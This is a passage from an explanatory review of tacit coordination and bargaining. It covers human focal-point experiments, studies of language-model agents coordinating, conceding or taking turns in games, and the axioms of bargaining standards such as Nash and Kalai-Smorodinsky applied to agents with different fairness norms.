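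Isoni and colleagues also tried tables with four and eight discs, where players could treat a cluster of discs as a unit, or give up a disputed disc near the middle and keep the rest. Spatial cues still raised agreement and earnings substantially, even though players could combine claims in many more ways.

### When players cannot see each other's payoffs

In most experiments, both players know exactly how much each would earn, but companies that send agents to negotiate often know much less about each other. In *Focal Points and Payoff Information in Tacit Bargaining*, Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues (2017) suspected that the usual design exaggerates conflict, and that people would follow a cue more readily if they couldn't be sure their interests clashed.

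Each disc had two halves that showed its value to each player, such as £10 to one and £11 to the other. Every player valued one disc more highly. Their interests conflicted if they both preferred the same disc, but otherwise each could take the one they preferred. In one condition, players saw all the values, and in another they saw only their own. In a third, they knew the two possible values but not which disc had which value for whom.

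When players see only their own values, those values don't help them predict what their partner will do. If both claim the disc they value more, they agree when they value different discs and clash when they value the same one. If each claims the disc nearer to them, they always agree. Isoni and colleagues therefore predicted more agreement than when both players can see that their interests conflict, but they found, if anything, less. Players seemed unable to ignore their own values, even though knowing them could not help them coordinate.

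Hiding all the values worked better, but not as well as theory suggests. Neither disc then had a higher expected value for anyone, so the players had no more reason to disagree than in a pure coordination game. They still claimed the near disc significantly less often than players in an equivalent game of that kind. The possibility of a conflict may be enough to distract people from a cue.

When players can talk, information about payoffs affects which agreement stands out. Isoni, Sugden and Zheng describe experiments from around 1980 in which two people with different prizes negotiated over how to split 100 points, with each point giving its holder a 1% chance of winning their own prize. With prizes of $20 and $5, for instance, splitting the points equally gives expected winnings of $10 and $2.50, while a split of 20 to 80 gives each person $4. If the person with the smaller prize did not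 know both prizes, people tended to split the points equally, which favoured the person with the larger prize. Otherwise, agreements moved towards equal expected winnings.

### When players can talk

Schelling thought that cues would remain powerful even when people could negotiate. If talks have a deadline, both sides must act at the last moment without hearing from each other. If both know that a cue will decide the outcome at that point, neither has a reason to accept less during the talks than the cue would give them.

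Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues (2014), in *Efficiency, Equality, and Labeling*, tested this idea by giving players of the disc game 90 seconds to make, see and withdraw claims. Most pairs settled on a division that shared out all the money and made their earnings as equal as possible, whether or not the discs' positions suggested that division. In one game, four discs worth £2 each were near one player and three worth £1 each were near the other. If each player took the nearer discs, they would earn £8 and £3, but they could also divide the discs to earn £6 and £5.

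Cues served as tie-breakers when this principle allowed more than one division. If there is a £6 disc near one base and a £5 disc near the other, for example, giving either player the £6 disc is equally efficient and equally unequal. In such games, closeness often influenced who got the larger share.

### Which explanation fits

Level-k reasoning can explain why people mismatch over small differences in payoff. But the version in which labels only break ties can't explain why near discs succeed at values of 6 and 5. A version in which level-0 players favour the near disc does better. If they claim it 60% of the time, level-1 players in both roles also claim their near disc when the discs are worth 6 and 5. When the discs are worth 10 and 1, both level-1 players claim the 10. It is hard to predict whether people's instinctive choice will follow the cue or the higher payoff.

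Team reasoning, in which players ask what they should do as a pair, has the opposite weakness. It fits how people play the equal games but not the unequal letter games. A pair that always follows the label does better than one that doesn't, so simple team reasoning recommends the label even when payoffs differ. Perhaps conflict makes people stop thinking as a team. In *Coordination games with asymmetric payoffs*, van Elten and Penczynski (2019) gave people an incentive to explain their reasoning to others in their group. Team reasoning played an important role when payoffs were equal, while level-k reasoning led to frequent mismatches when they were unequal.

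However, people sometimes use team reasoning even when their interests conflict. Isoni and colleagues' 2017 paper cites two earlier games by Faillo, Smerilli and Sugden in which players had to choose the same one of three unlabelled options. In both games, two options paid 10 to one player and 9 to the other. In one game, the third option paid 9 and 8, and only 5.6% chose it, although it was the odd one out. In the other, it paid 9 to each player, and 69% chose it. A level-k reasoner would never choose the third option in either game, because another option always offers at least as much. People seem willing to give up a chance of 10 for a plan that both can recognise, but not to accept a plan only because it is unique.

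*Novel evidence of team reasoning in spatially-framed experimental bargaining games* (Isoni and Sugden, 2025) reports further support from the disc game, where players were more likely to claim near discs than far ones. It also found that players whom the cue favoured sometimes declined the advantage. An older experiment in Isoni, Sugden and Zheng's review shows the same reluctance. Two players could share £10 if together they held four aces. When one player contributed three aces and the other contributed one, a third of those with one ace asked for only £2.50, but just 12% of those with three asked for £7.50. Neither theory predicts that people will turn down an advantage their partner is willing to give them.

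Another explanation is virtual bargaining, the theory that people who can't talk imagine a negotiation and do what they think they would have agreed. *Coordination in Dynamic Interactions by Converging on Tacitly Agreed Joint Plans* (Le Pargneux, Zeitoun and colleagues, 2024) tested this theory with a game of 30 rounds. In each round, two players decided separately whether to press a button that took about 2 points from the other. If exactly one pressed, both also received a bonus of about 5 points, so the one who pressed gained 7 and the other gained 3. If both pressed, they gained nothing, and if neither did, they gained 1 each.

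One player was red and the other blue, and before each round both saw the roll of a die with red, blue and yellow faces. They could tacitly agree that each would press only when the die showed their own colour, using the die much as players use the shared coin in Bach or Stravinsky. They could also ignore the die and take turns. Le Pargneux and colleagues modelled a player who tracks when the partner has pressed, infers which arrangement the partner is following and plays their own part in it.

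This model reproduced 67.0% of choices, compared with 61.5% for a model that repeats rewarded actions. By one standard measure of fit, it was the best model for 36 of 118 participants, while the reward model was best for 30. By another measure that penalises complexity more heavily, the figures were 24 and 30. This suggests that some people look for a tacit agreement, but many appear to play in other ways.

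Virtual bargaining explains less about games that people play only once, because the model chooses between arrangements by observing the partner, which is impossible in a single round. The 2014 disc experiment does suggest what people would agree to if they could talk. With discs worth 6 and 5, they would probably let closeness decide, as most silent players did. But talking was highly effective in helping players agree, whereas silent players with discs worth 10 and 1 earned only 37% of the money. Players who only imagine an agreement can't be sure that their partner has imagined the same one.

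### What lets a cue survive conflict

Cues seem most likely to keep working when interests conflict if they connect each player to a particular share. Players can see from a disc's nearness what each should claim, whereas the letter X only picks out a plan, and they have to work out who gains from it. Suppose the haulier and the warehouse must choose a schedule without talking. Listing the early schedule first is like marking it with the letter X, while a custom that the dock's owner sets the hour is more like a near disc, because it determines who yields.

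Games that distinguish the players provide similar evidence. Isoni, Sugden and Zheng describe a 1993 experiment by Cooper and colleagues with a Bach or Stravinsky game that paid 600 points to one player and 200 to the other. Without any cue, both chose Row's favourite plan in 19% of cases. This rose to 62% when Row moved first, although Column could not see the move. It was 63% when Row could opt out for less than either plan would pay, and 96% when Row could send a non-binding message. These cues worked despite a threefold difference in payoffs, but they all favoured Row.

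The disc game and the letter game differ in other ways. Players in the disc game claim objects, while players in the letter game choose from a list with both payoffs printed beside each option, according to the instructions in the 2008 paper's web appendix. No experiment described here changes only whether the cue assigns shares to players, so this explanation remains an inference.

A cue is also more likely to work if it doesn't decide who gets the larger payoff. Isoni, Sugden and Zheng tested this with a game in which a couple must meet at one of two pizza restaurants, and the same person will enjoy the meal more at either one. The payoffs were as far apart as 17 and 4, but the players had no reason to disagree about where to meet. They agreed less often than in pure coordination games but more often than in Bach or Stravinsky, so unequal payoffs hinder agreement, though less than conflict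 over the choice does.

Finally, both players must expect each other to follow the same kind of cue, and the kind they follow may depend on where they come from. In *Culture-dependent strategies in coordination games*, Jackson and Xing (2014) ran online games with over 1,000 people, mostly from India and the United States. Two of the options heavily favoured one player, and a third gave both the same amount but a slightly lower total. When the researchers made one of the unequal options salient, Indian participants were more likely than Americans to follow the cue. Americans responded more strongly when the equal option was salient.

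## Do language-model agents find the same focal points, and do they yield or take turns?

A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more text. To play a game, an agent built on one reads a description of the options and payoffs and replies with its choice. Because the models are trained on human writing, these agents may pick up the cues people use to coordinate. They may also coordinate on cues that people would never notice.

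Two language-model agents can fail to agree on a plan because different options stand out to them, because each holds out for the plan it prefers, or because one starts taking turns and the other misses the pattern. These failures need different remedies. For example, teaching an agent which options people find obvious does not stop it from insisting on its own favourite.

### What stands out to a model

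*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 20 models on questions that Bardsley and colleagues had put to people in Amsterdam and Nottingham, with 14 questions from each city. Each model answered every question 90 times, with the options in three random orders. As in the original experiment, the models were asked to pick freely, guess a partner's choice or try to match it.

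The main comparison pools seven models from the Llama, Qwen and GPT-oss families. When the models picked freely, they agreed with one another more often than people did. When they tried to match, they did about as well as people on the Amsterdam questions but clearly worse on the Nottingham ones.

People and models favoured different answers on several of the Nottingham questions. Given five times of the week, people trying to match overwhelmingly chose Saturday night, while the models split between two answers. Given Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario, people chose Florida, while the models tended to take whichever option came first. When guessing a partner's choice among five years, people mostly said 2000, but many models chose 1979, the only prime number on the list. Given five prizes, people chose money and the models most often chose chocolate. On the prize question, people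 scored 4.33 on the normalised coordination index, where 1 is chance and 5 is perfect agreement, and the models scored 2.71.

Taking the first option works only if both agents see the options in the same order. If each sees five options in its own random order, they match one time in five on average. Aharon and colleagues also found that GPT-oss-120B favoured central options in Nottingham, such as the middle of an ordered set, while people there used a wider mix of cues.

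### More reasoning and better prompts

The GPT-oss models have low, medium and high reasoning settings. Higher settings did not improve coordination and sometimes made it worse. GPT-oss-120B often wrote out an elaborate argument and then chose the first option anyway. Extra reasoning can also lead the model to a cue that is too obscure. When a prompt asked for culturally relevant answers, the model at its high setting often chose 1978 over 2000 because Nottingham Forest football club won the league in 1978.

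The prompt about culture did help overall. It placed the model in the city in question, gave it a human partner from there and asked for what the two of them would like as locals. The table shows the average index when models from one family tried to match each other:

| Questions | Prompt | People | Llama models | Qwen models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam | Plain | 1.85 | 2.24 | 1.92 |
| Amsterdam | Culture | 1.85 | 2.59 | 2.80 |
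| Nottingham | Plain | 2.18 | 2.50 | 2.14 |
| Nottingham | Culture | 2.18 | 2.66 | 2.31 |

The culture prompt also raised the models' pooled results to the human level or above in both cities. Two other prompts, one asking for the option most unlike the rest and one listing several kinds of salience, had little effect on the pooled Nottingham results. Besides adding the cue, the culture prompt described the partner as a person rather than another language model, as in the plain version, so some of the gain may come from that change.

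Models can have a high index and still choose differently from people. When asked for the odd one out among the five places, models scored 2.86 and people scored 2.88. But nearly all the models chose Ontario, the only place outside the United States, while most people chose Florida.

Aharon and colleagues measured this problem by mixing answers from people and GPT-oss-120B. With the plain prompt, the mixed group's matching index was 0.54 lower than for people alone in Amsterdam and 0.87 lower in Nottingham. The culture prompt narrowed these gaps to 0.09 and 0.49, so people matched better with the model than before, but still not as well as with other people.

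In another test, models had to mark on a map where a missing hiker would turn up. Across 65 real incidents, the best prompt about human movement and salient terrain reduced the average error by only 11 metres. Attention to salience helps only if the other person did end up somewhere salient. In the 36 cases where GPT-5.5 judged that the hiker had ended up near a salient feature, such as a trail junction, the prompt reduced the error from 2,580 to 2,410 metres.

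### Claiming and conceding on the Bargaining Table

The players' preferences don't conflict in any of these questions. To study conflicting preferences, Aharon and colleagues used the Bargaining Table, a relative of Isoni and colleagues' disc game with the same kind of board. Instead of claiming discs, a blue player and an orange player each decide which of them should get each disc. If they agree on a disc, its new owner gets its value. If they disagree, both lose 20% of its value, even if each was trying to give it to the other.

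With *k* discs, each player has 2ᵏ ways to assign them, which makes 4ᵏ combinations. If neither player randomises, the Nash equilibria are the 2ᵏ combinations in which the players agree on every disc, because a player who deviates only turns agreed discs into contested ones. With five discs, that is 32 out of 1,024. All the equilibria share out the full value on the board, so they differ only in who gets what.

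The penalty is too small to discourage claiming. Suppose a player expects the other to concede a disc worth *v* with probability *p*. On average, claiming it earns *pv* − 0.2*v*(1 − *p*) and conceding it earns −0.2*pv*, so claiming is better whenever *p* is above 1/7, or about 14%. But if both players claim every disc, both lose money.

The researchers paired a GPT-oss model with the recorded choices of students from a 2020 experiment by Mizrahi and colleagues. They compared the model with human players and with two simple rules. The table gives total payoffs across the games when the orange player is a person:

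| Blue player | Blue's payoff | Orange's payoff | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person | 23.8 | 27.6 | 51.5 |
| Claims every disc | 37.5 | −11.1 | 26.4 |
| Gives each disc to the nearer player | 31.7 | 33.9 | 65.6 |
| A GPT-oss model | 29.1 | 31.7 | 60.8 |

The model's choices most closely matched the rule that gives each disc to the nearer player. It conceded enough that its partner ended up with slightly more than it did, and the pair did better than two people. The model would have earned about 8 points more by claiming everything. The students had already made their choices, so they could not punish a greedy partner. When both players claim everything, each loses 20.8.

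The researchers also varied the instructions and the size of the model. Each cell gives the model's average payoff, then the person's:

| Instruction to the model | GPT-oss-20B | GPT-oss-120B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.5, 18.8 | 28.5, 32.0 |
| Maximise the joint payoff | 29.9, 18.1 | 29.1, 32.9 |
| Maximise your own payoff | 25.3, 15.0 | 27.3, 31.5 |
| Anticipate the other player and prefer discs they are unlikely to take | 24.3, 26.4 | 28.4, 33.3 |
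| Use a list of salience principles | 26.9, 9.6 | 28.7, 30.2 |

Without special instructions, the larger model earned no more than the smaller one, but its partner earned 13 points more because the pair contested fewer discs. Telling a model to maximise its own payoff lowered that payoff at both sizes, even though claiming every disc would have raised it. Higher reasoning settings did not improve payoffs here either. Llama and Qwen models with no special instructions claimed slightly more discs and earned slightly more than GPT-oss.

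In these results, the model tends to yield to people when position suggests who should get what, but the results do not show how two models would divide the same board.

### Insisting on a favourite and taking turns

People who play Bach or Stravinsky repeatedly often end up taking turns. *Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, *Nature Human Behaviour*, 2025) tested whether models do the same. The models played ten rounds. In each round, one player got 10 and the other 7 if their choices matched, and both got nothing if they didn't.

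When GPT-4 played with a simple program that alternated between the two plans, starting with the one worth more to GPT-4, GPT-4 chose that plan every time. The two therefore matched in only half the rounds, and GPT-4 earned 50 points instead of the 85 it would have earned by following the alternation. The result held when Akata and colleagues changed the option names, the currency and the cover story. When they changed the payoffs so that the other option was worth more to GPT-4, it kept choosing that one.

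To check whether GPT-4 failed because it had not detected the pattern, the researchers asked it to predict its partner's next move. It predicted the alternation correctly from round 5 as a player, and from round 3 as an outside observer reading the same history. GPT-4 could therefore predict the alternation when asked, but did not act on it by default.

Asking GPT-4 to predict its partner's move before choosing its own led it to alternate from round 5. The pair then matched in 80% of rounds, and GPT-4's total rose from 50 to 71. In an experiment with 195 people, those who played against GPT-4 prompted this way coordinated more often and earned more than those who played against ordinary GPT-4. They were also more likely to believe they were playing with a person.

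Predicting the partner makes an agent more willing to yield, but it did not lead to turn-taking in these games. When the predict-first version faced ordinary GPT-4, it gave way in nearly every round. As the second player, it matched its partner's favourite every time, earning 70 points to ordinary GPT-4's 100. Two predict-first versions also matched in every round, always on the first player's favourite, while two ordinary versions matched in 60% of rounds.

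Instructions can also make agents more stubborn. Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025), in *FAIRGAME*, ran the same ten-round game with four models in five languages, and described each agent in its prompt as "cooperative" or "selfish". Coordination dropped sharply when agents were "selfish", although the payoffs had not changed. A self-interested agent would give way to a partner who always insists, since a payoff of 7 is better than nothing. The word "selfish" seems to have led the models to insist, which left both sides with less.

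Agents of all four models were more cooperative in French than in the other languages. The models also learned at different rates. Claude 3.5 Sonnet coordinated fairly well from the start and almost perfectly by round 10, while Llama 3.1 405B remained largely uncoordinated. Buscemi and colleagues plotted only whether the agents' choices matched, so a rising curve could mean either that the agents were taking turns or that one of them had given in.

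All of these models are old. Akata and colleagues used GPT-4, Claude 2, Llama 2 and two earlier OpenAI models, and the models in *FAIRGAME* date from early 2025 or before. The closest test of newer models is *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026), in which 25 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, played 38 games. Their coordination rates ranged from 62% to 85%, while their cooperation rates in the Prisoner's Dilemma varied far more, from 1.5% to 71.5%. The coordination rates combine several games, so we can't tell from them whether current models take turns.

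Agents that alternate between options are not necessarily taking turns. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026), most Qwen and Granite agents that could not exchange messages switched options every round, whichever game they were playing. In one of the games, Snowdrift, two drivers want a road cleared but each would rather the other shovelled it, so taking turns means choosing opposite actions. Yet among pairs that alternated perfectly, 88% of Qwen pairs and 80% of Granite pairs chose the same action as each other in every round. In Bach or Stravinsky, where players want to match, the same habit would look like ideal turn-taking if both agents started with the same option.

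### What copies of one model gain

Agents built on the same model have an obvious advantage, since whatever stands out to one probably stands out to the other. Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, measured it with 12 open questions, such as naming a city or a colour. They gave these to 16 models and 301 people, asking some to name anything, some to match a partner and some to avoid matching. The table shows how often two answers agreed:

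| Pair | Free choice | Trying to match | Trying to differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 14% | 31% | 4% |
| Two different models | 37% | 53% | 9% |
| Two copies of one model | 58% | 72% | 27% |

The models changed their answers when trying to match, giving the number 1 in 78.8% of attempts compared with 5.8% of free choices. Much of their success still came from already favoring similar answers, since pairs that agreed more when choosing freely also agreed more when trying to match. This similarity made them do worse when they had to choose different answers.

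In Bach or Stravinsky, similarity can help or hurt agents, depending on what they respond to. Two copies of an agent always match if they follow a rule about labels, such as "choose the first option on the shared list", but always mismatch if they follow a rule about roles, such as "choose my favourite". If identical agents randomise between insisting and giving way, they match at most half the time, for the same reason that limited the level-k players.

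In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found both patterns among copies that knew they shared a model and played only once. They scored the mixed equilibrium as 0, the best joint outcome as 1 and the worst as −1. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna scored between 0.47 and 0.60 in Bach or Stravinsky and two other games. If the payoffs were 3 and 2, those scores would mean the copies matched 72% to 79% of the time, so they must have been using something other than their roles. A small Google model, Gemma 4 e4B, scored −0.88, equivalent to matching about 6% of the time. Sinishaw and colleagues think such failures occur because identical reasoners have nothing to break the tie between them.

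When copies of a model find a tie-breaker, it may favour the same side every time. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026), in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, had four older open models play 50 rounds of a version of the game with opera and football as the options. When the models answered without reasoning, copies of three of them settled on opera, player A's favourite, in almost every round. So did most pairs of different models, whichever model was player A. Opera was also listed first, so either player A's role or the order of the options could explain this. When the models reasoned first, player B began to press for football, and copies of those three models coordinated less well.

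If the haulier and the warehouse use the same model but write different instructions, perhaps in different languages, they may lose much of the benefit of sharing a model. Ballestero and colleagues found that giving the models different personas reduced agreement, much as pairing different models did. Telling a model that its partner was an identical copy made little difference on average, so an agent may not adjust much even when it knows who its partner is.

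Companies that use different models have even less reason to rely on similarity. Pairs of different models averaged 53%, well above the human rate, but on questions where nobody's interests conflicted. Results also depend on the partner. In *GT-HarmBench* (2026), which covers several kinds of game, Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.64 with a copy of itself and an average of 0.58 with 14 other models, while Gemini 3 Pro did about equally well with both.

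A team of different models can do better than its weakest member would with copies of itself. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026) tested teams at Hanabi, a card game in which all players share one score. Teams of Grok 3 Mini copies averaged 14.9, and teams of o4-mini copies averaged 11.3. In preliminary results, teams that mixed the two models scored between those averages. Hanabi players take many turns and can see what their teammates do, so they have a chance to adapt, unlike agents that choose a schedule once without communicating.

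## Can agents settle the disagreement by a shared standard of fairness?

A cue such as list order can bring two agents to the same plan, but it gives the worse-off agent no reason to think the plan is right. The haulier and the warehouse could instead agree on a standard of fairness and have both agents work out which schedule meets it. If both agents know all the payoffs and use the same standard, each can predict the other's choice without communicating.

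### Four standards

Suppose both agents can see the same coin flip or die roll, so a plan can also be a lottery between the two schedules. Let *v*₁ and *v*₂ be Row's and Column's expected payoffs from a plan, and *d*₁ and *d*₂ their disagreement payoffs. An agent's gain from a plan is *v* − *d*.

The utilitarian standard selects the plan with the highest total payoff. The egalitarian standard selects the plan that makes the smaller of the two agents' gains as large as possible. In *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), John Nash proposed choosing the plan with the highest product of the two gains. In *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem* (1975), Kalai and Smorodinsky proposed giving both agents the same fraction of their maximum gains and making that fraction as large as possible. An agent's maximum gain is the most it could gain without pushing the other below its disagreement payoff.

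In the asymmetric game, B pays 4 and 1, S pays 2 and 2, and the disagreement payoffs are 0. The standards give these results:

| Standard | What it maximises | Chance of B | Row | Column |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | *v*₁ + *v*₂ | 100% | 4 | 1 |
| Egalitarian | the smaller of *v*₁ − *d*₁ and *v*₂ − *d*₂ | 0% | 2 | 2 |
| Nash | (*v*₁ − *d*₁)(*v*₂ − *d*₂) | 50% | 3 | 1.5 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | the smaller of (*v*₁ − *d*₁)/(*m*₁ − *d*₁) and (*v*₂ − *d*₂)/(*m*₂ − *d*₂) | 50% | 3 | 1.5 |

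If *p* is the probability of B, Row expects 2 + 2*p* and Column expects 2 − *p*. The total, 4 + *p*, is highest when *p* is 1. Column never gains more than Row, so the smaller gain is highest when *p* is 0. The Nash standard maximizes the product, 4 + 2*p* − 2*p*², which peaks at 4.5 when *p* is 1/2. The Kalai-Smorodinsky standard gives the same result, because each agent then gets 75% of its maximum (4 for Row and 2 for Column). Without a lottery or a rota, the two schedules tie under both standards, because each has a product of 4 and gives one agent only half of its maximum.

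All four standards need cardinal payoffs, unlike rules that work from rankings alone. Only the utilitarian standard ignores disagreement payoffs, so under the other three an agent can gain from having a better fallback.

### The axioms that separate them

Economists compare standards by their axioms, which are general properties that a standard may or may not have. Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, surveys the main ones. All four standards are impartial, so swapping the agents' positions simply swaps their payoffs. All four also select Pareto-efficient plans, although strict equality of gains can sometimes mean passing up a benefit to one agent that would cost the other nothing. The standards differ on three other axioms:

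| Axiom | Utilitarian | Egalitarian | Nash | Kalai-Smorodinsky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scale invariance | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Individual monotonicity | No | Yes | No | Yes |

A standard is scale-invariant if changing the units of one agent's payoffs does not change the plan it selects. Doubling Column's payoffs makes the game symmetric, so any impartial and efficient standard that gives equal payoffs in symmetric problems must select the fair coin in the doubled game. If the standard is also scale-invariant, it must select the coin in the original game too. This is why Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky agree here. The same doubling moves the egalitarian standard from S to the coin and makes the utilitarian standard indifferent, so both require a common unit.

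A standard satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives if removing plans it did not select never changes its selection. Suppose the companies could also deliver overnight, which would pay Row 6 and Column 0. The Nash standard still selects the coin toss between B and S. The Kalai-Smorodinsky standard now entitles Row to more because Row's maximum has risen to 6, so the payoffs become 3.6 for Row and 1.2 for Column. Whether this change is a flaw depends on whether giving up a better option should strengthen an agent's claim. The egalitarian standard still selects S, while the utilitarian standard now selects the overnight schedule, which pays Column nothing.

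Individual monotonicity means that an agent never loses when better plans become available, provided that the other agent's maximum stays the same. Suppose the warehouse finds a way to make early deliveries less costly, which raises its payoff from B from 1 to 1.2. The Nash standard then selects B 75% of the time, and the warehouse's overall payoff falls from 1.5 to 1.4. Under Kalai-Smorodinsky, its overall payoff rises to about 1.56. A company bound by the Nash standard might therefore prefer not to make the improvement.

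Nash proved that his standard is the only one that is efficient, symmetric, scale invariant and independent of irrelevant alternatives. He first rescales the payoffs so that disagreement gives each agent 0 and the plan with the highest product of payoffs gives each agent 1. No available plan then has a total payoff above 2. He then enlarges the problem to a symmetric one in which the total still can't exceed 2. Symmetry and efficiency require a payoff of 1 for each agent in this larger problem. The plan that gives those payoffs was already available in the smaller problem, so independence requires it there too.

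Kalai and Smorodinsky proved that only one standard satisfies Nash's axioms when individual monotonicity replaces independence. Their standard and Nash's sometimes select different plans, so no standard can satisfy both sets of axioms, and developers have to decide which property to give up.

### How two impartial agents can end up with nothing

Suppose the haulier's developers choose the utilitarian standard and the warehouse's developers choose the egalitarian one. Row plays B, Column plays S, and both get 0. They also get 0 if they swap standards, because Row then plays S, which Column prefers, and Column plays B, which Row prefers. So they can fail to coordinate even when neither company chooses the standard that suits it.

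Stastny and colleagues named this problem normative disagreement. It differs from simple stubbornness, where an agent demands a plan that no impartial standard supports. In their example, one plan gives the first player 15 and the second player 10, and another gives them 1 and 11. The second player prefers the second plan, but it has a lower total, a wider gap between the players and a much lower payoff for the worse-off player. Agents that accept only impartial standards can rule out such a plan, but in the asymmetric game they still have several defensible plans to choose from.

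### Testing agents with different standards

Stastny and colleagues trained agents in four games. Two of them, the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game, have one obvious way to cooperate. In the Coin Game, a red and a blue player move around a grid picking up coins. Each coin earns the player who takes it 1, but if it is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2. Their combined payoff is highest when they leave each other's coins alone.

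The other two games, the repeated asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky game and a modified Coin Game, allow several kinds of cooperation. The modified Coin Game has a cooperation coin, which the players can collect only by stepping on it together, and a disagreement coin, which only the player of its colour can collect. Always sharing the cooperation coin gives the highest total payoff but benefits one player more. A standard that values equality lets the other player collect some disagreement coins as compensation.

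Stastny and colleagues' working draft uses two learning methods. In the first, each learner takes account of its influence on the other's learning, without an explicit standard of fairness. The draft reports that nearly all pairs trained together with this method in Bach or Stravinsky ended up always playing B, alternating, or always playing S, which are the plans that the utilitarian, Nash and egalitarian standards select. Agents can therefore end up following different standards even if no developer chose one.

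The second method is a form of tit-for-tat that takes a welfare function as input. It trains one policy to maximise that function and another to punish the partner by minimising the partner's payoff. The agent plays the cooperative policy until it detects a defection, then punishes for a while. The researchers gave some agents the utilitarian function and others an inequity-averse one, which subtracts a penalty from the players' total payoff for any gap between their recent earnings.

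They then compared self-play, in which agents trained together play each other, with cross-play, in which agents from separate training runs do. In the Prisoner's Dilemma and the original Coin Game, agents usually cooperated in cross-play too. The working draft gives average payoffs over 40 training runs for the tit-for-tat agents in asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky:

| Pairing | Row | Column |
|---|---|---|
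| Both utilitarian, trained together | 3.97 | 1.01 |
| Both utilitarian, trained separately | 3.87 | 0.97 |
| Both inequity-averse, trained separately | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| One of each | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Agents trained separately lost little if they had the same standard of fairness, but lost everything if they did not. The published experiments excluded runs in which utilitarian agents had learned the egalitarian plan, so the results show what happens when standards differ, but not how often training would make them differ.

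In the modified Coin Game, the damage from mixing standards depended on which player held which. Scores ran from 0 for a breakdown to 1 for the best possible result under either standard. Two utilitarian agents scored 0.82 and two inequity-averse agents 0.95. A mixed pair scored 0.12 when the inequity-averse agent was the one to be compensated, but 0.92 when it was the one to give compensation. A likely reason is that a utilitarian agent treats its partner's compensation as theft and punishes it. It has nothing to punish when its partner is the one giving compensation.

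### Agents that can change their standard

To deal with such misunderstandings, Stastny and colleagues gave the tit-for-tat agent a set of acceptable standards instead of just one. They call such an agent norm-adaptive. It works as follows:

1. The agent picks a standard from its set, at random or by preference, and plays the cooperative policy for it.
2. If the partner does something else, the agent first checks whether the partner is merely following a different standard. If so, it picks again from its own set.
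3. If the partner's behavior looks like defection instead, the agent punishes it as before.

The order of the checks prevents the agent from punishing an honest difference of opinion.

Two such agents can settle on a plan if they accept at least one standard in common, and they never agree otherwise. If both accept the same two standards and pick again at random after each mismatch, they have an even chance of agreeing on each attempt and need two attempts on average. If one accepts the utilitarian and Nash standards and the other accepts the Nash and egalitarian ones, they agree only when both pick Nash. That happens one time in four, so they need four attempts on average.

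In the modified Coin Game, the worst pairing's score rose from 0.12 to 0.91 when the utilitarian agent accepted both standards, and to 0.69 when its partner did. These agents knew each other's payoffs exactly and chose from a short list of standards that the researchers had written, advantages that real agents may lack.

### Why flexibility invites exploitation

The working draft also describes a version in which the agents announce their acceptable standards before playing. They pick one at random from those they share, and if they share none, each falls back on its own default. With the utilitarian and inequity-averse standards, the payoffs were:

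| | Column accepts utilitarian only | Column accepts inequity-averse only | Column accepts both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row accepts utilitarian only | 4, 1 | 0, 0 | 4, 1 |
| Row accepts inequity-averse only | 0, 0 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| Row accepts both | 4, 1 | 2, 2 | 3, 1.5 |

If both agents are flexible, Row averages 3 and Column averages 1.5. But Row can raise its payoff to 4 by accepting only the utilitarian standard, and Column can raise its own to 2 by accepting only the inequity-averse one. If both do so, they get nothing. The developers therefore face much the same problem as their agents, since each wants to be the one that insists on its preferred standard.

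Stastny and colleagues argue that this trade-off between robustness and exploitability does not depend on the protocol. Suppose Row has a utilitarian policy and Column an egalitarian one, and that each policy forms a Nash equilibrium with a partner that follows the same standard. Row's best response to an egalitarian Column earns it 2, so its utilitarian policy can earn at most 2. By the same reasoning, Column can earn at most 1. But every efficient plan gives at least one of them more than its limit. If the two reach an efficient plan, at least one of them must be using a policy that is not part of such an equilibrium, and a less flexible partner could exploit it. *Cooperative Oracles* formalises a partial defence, in which each player has its own set of outcomes it does not regard as exploitation.

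### Bargaining over the standard itself

Van Damme (1986), in *The Nash bargaining solution is optimal*, studied whether self-interested agents could settle on a standard by bargaining over it. In the game, each of two agents declares a standard. As Kıbrıs explains, if the two standards select different plans, the game removes every plan that gives an agent more than its own standard would give it. The agents then apply their standards to the remaining plans, and repeat this as often as necessary.

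In the delivery problem with the overnight schedule, suppose Row declares Kalai-Smorodinsky and claims 3.6, while Column declares Nash and claims 1.5. No plan gives both agents what they claim, so the game removes every plan that gives either agent more than its claim. This lowers Row's maximum, which reduces its claim under Kalai-Smorodinsky to about 3.27. Repeating the process reduces Row's claim to about 3.13 and eventually to 3. Column's claim stays at 1.5 because the Nash standard does not depend on the removed plans. Van Damme showed that, for a large class of standards, the only equilibrium is for both agents to declare Nash.

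The result depends on the rules of the game. *A non-cooperative approach to meta-bargaining theory* modifies a similar procedure so that only the egalitarian standard is an equilibrium. Naeve-Steinweg (1999) points out that van Damme's procedure can lead to an inefficient plan, and proposes a version that avoids some of its defects. Trockel (2002), in *A universal meta bargaining implementation of the Nash solution*, lets agents declare any standard and still supports the Nash solution. Agents that disagree about standards could therefore also disagree about which procedure to use. The argument also does not apply to a developer who holds a standard on principle and would not trade it for a better payoff.

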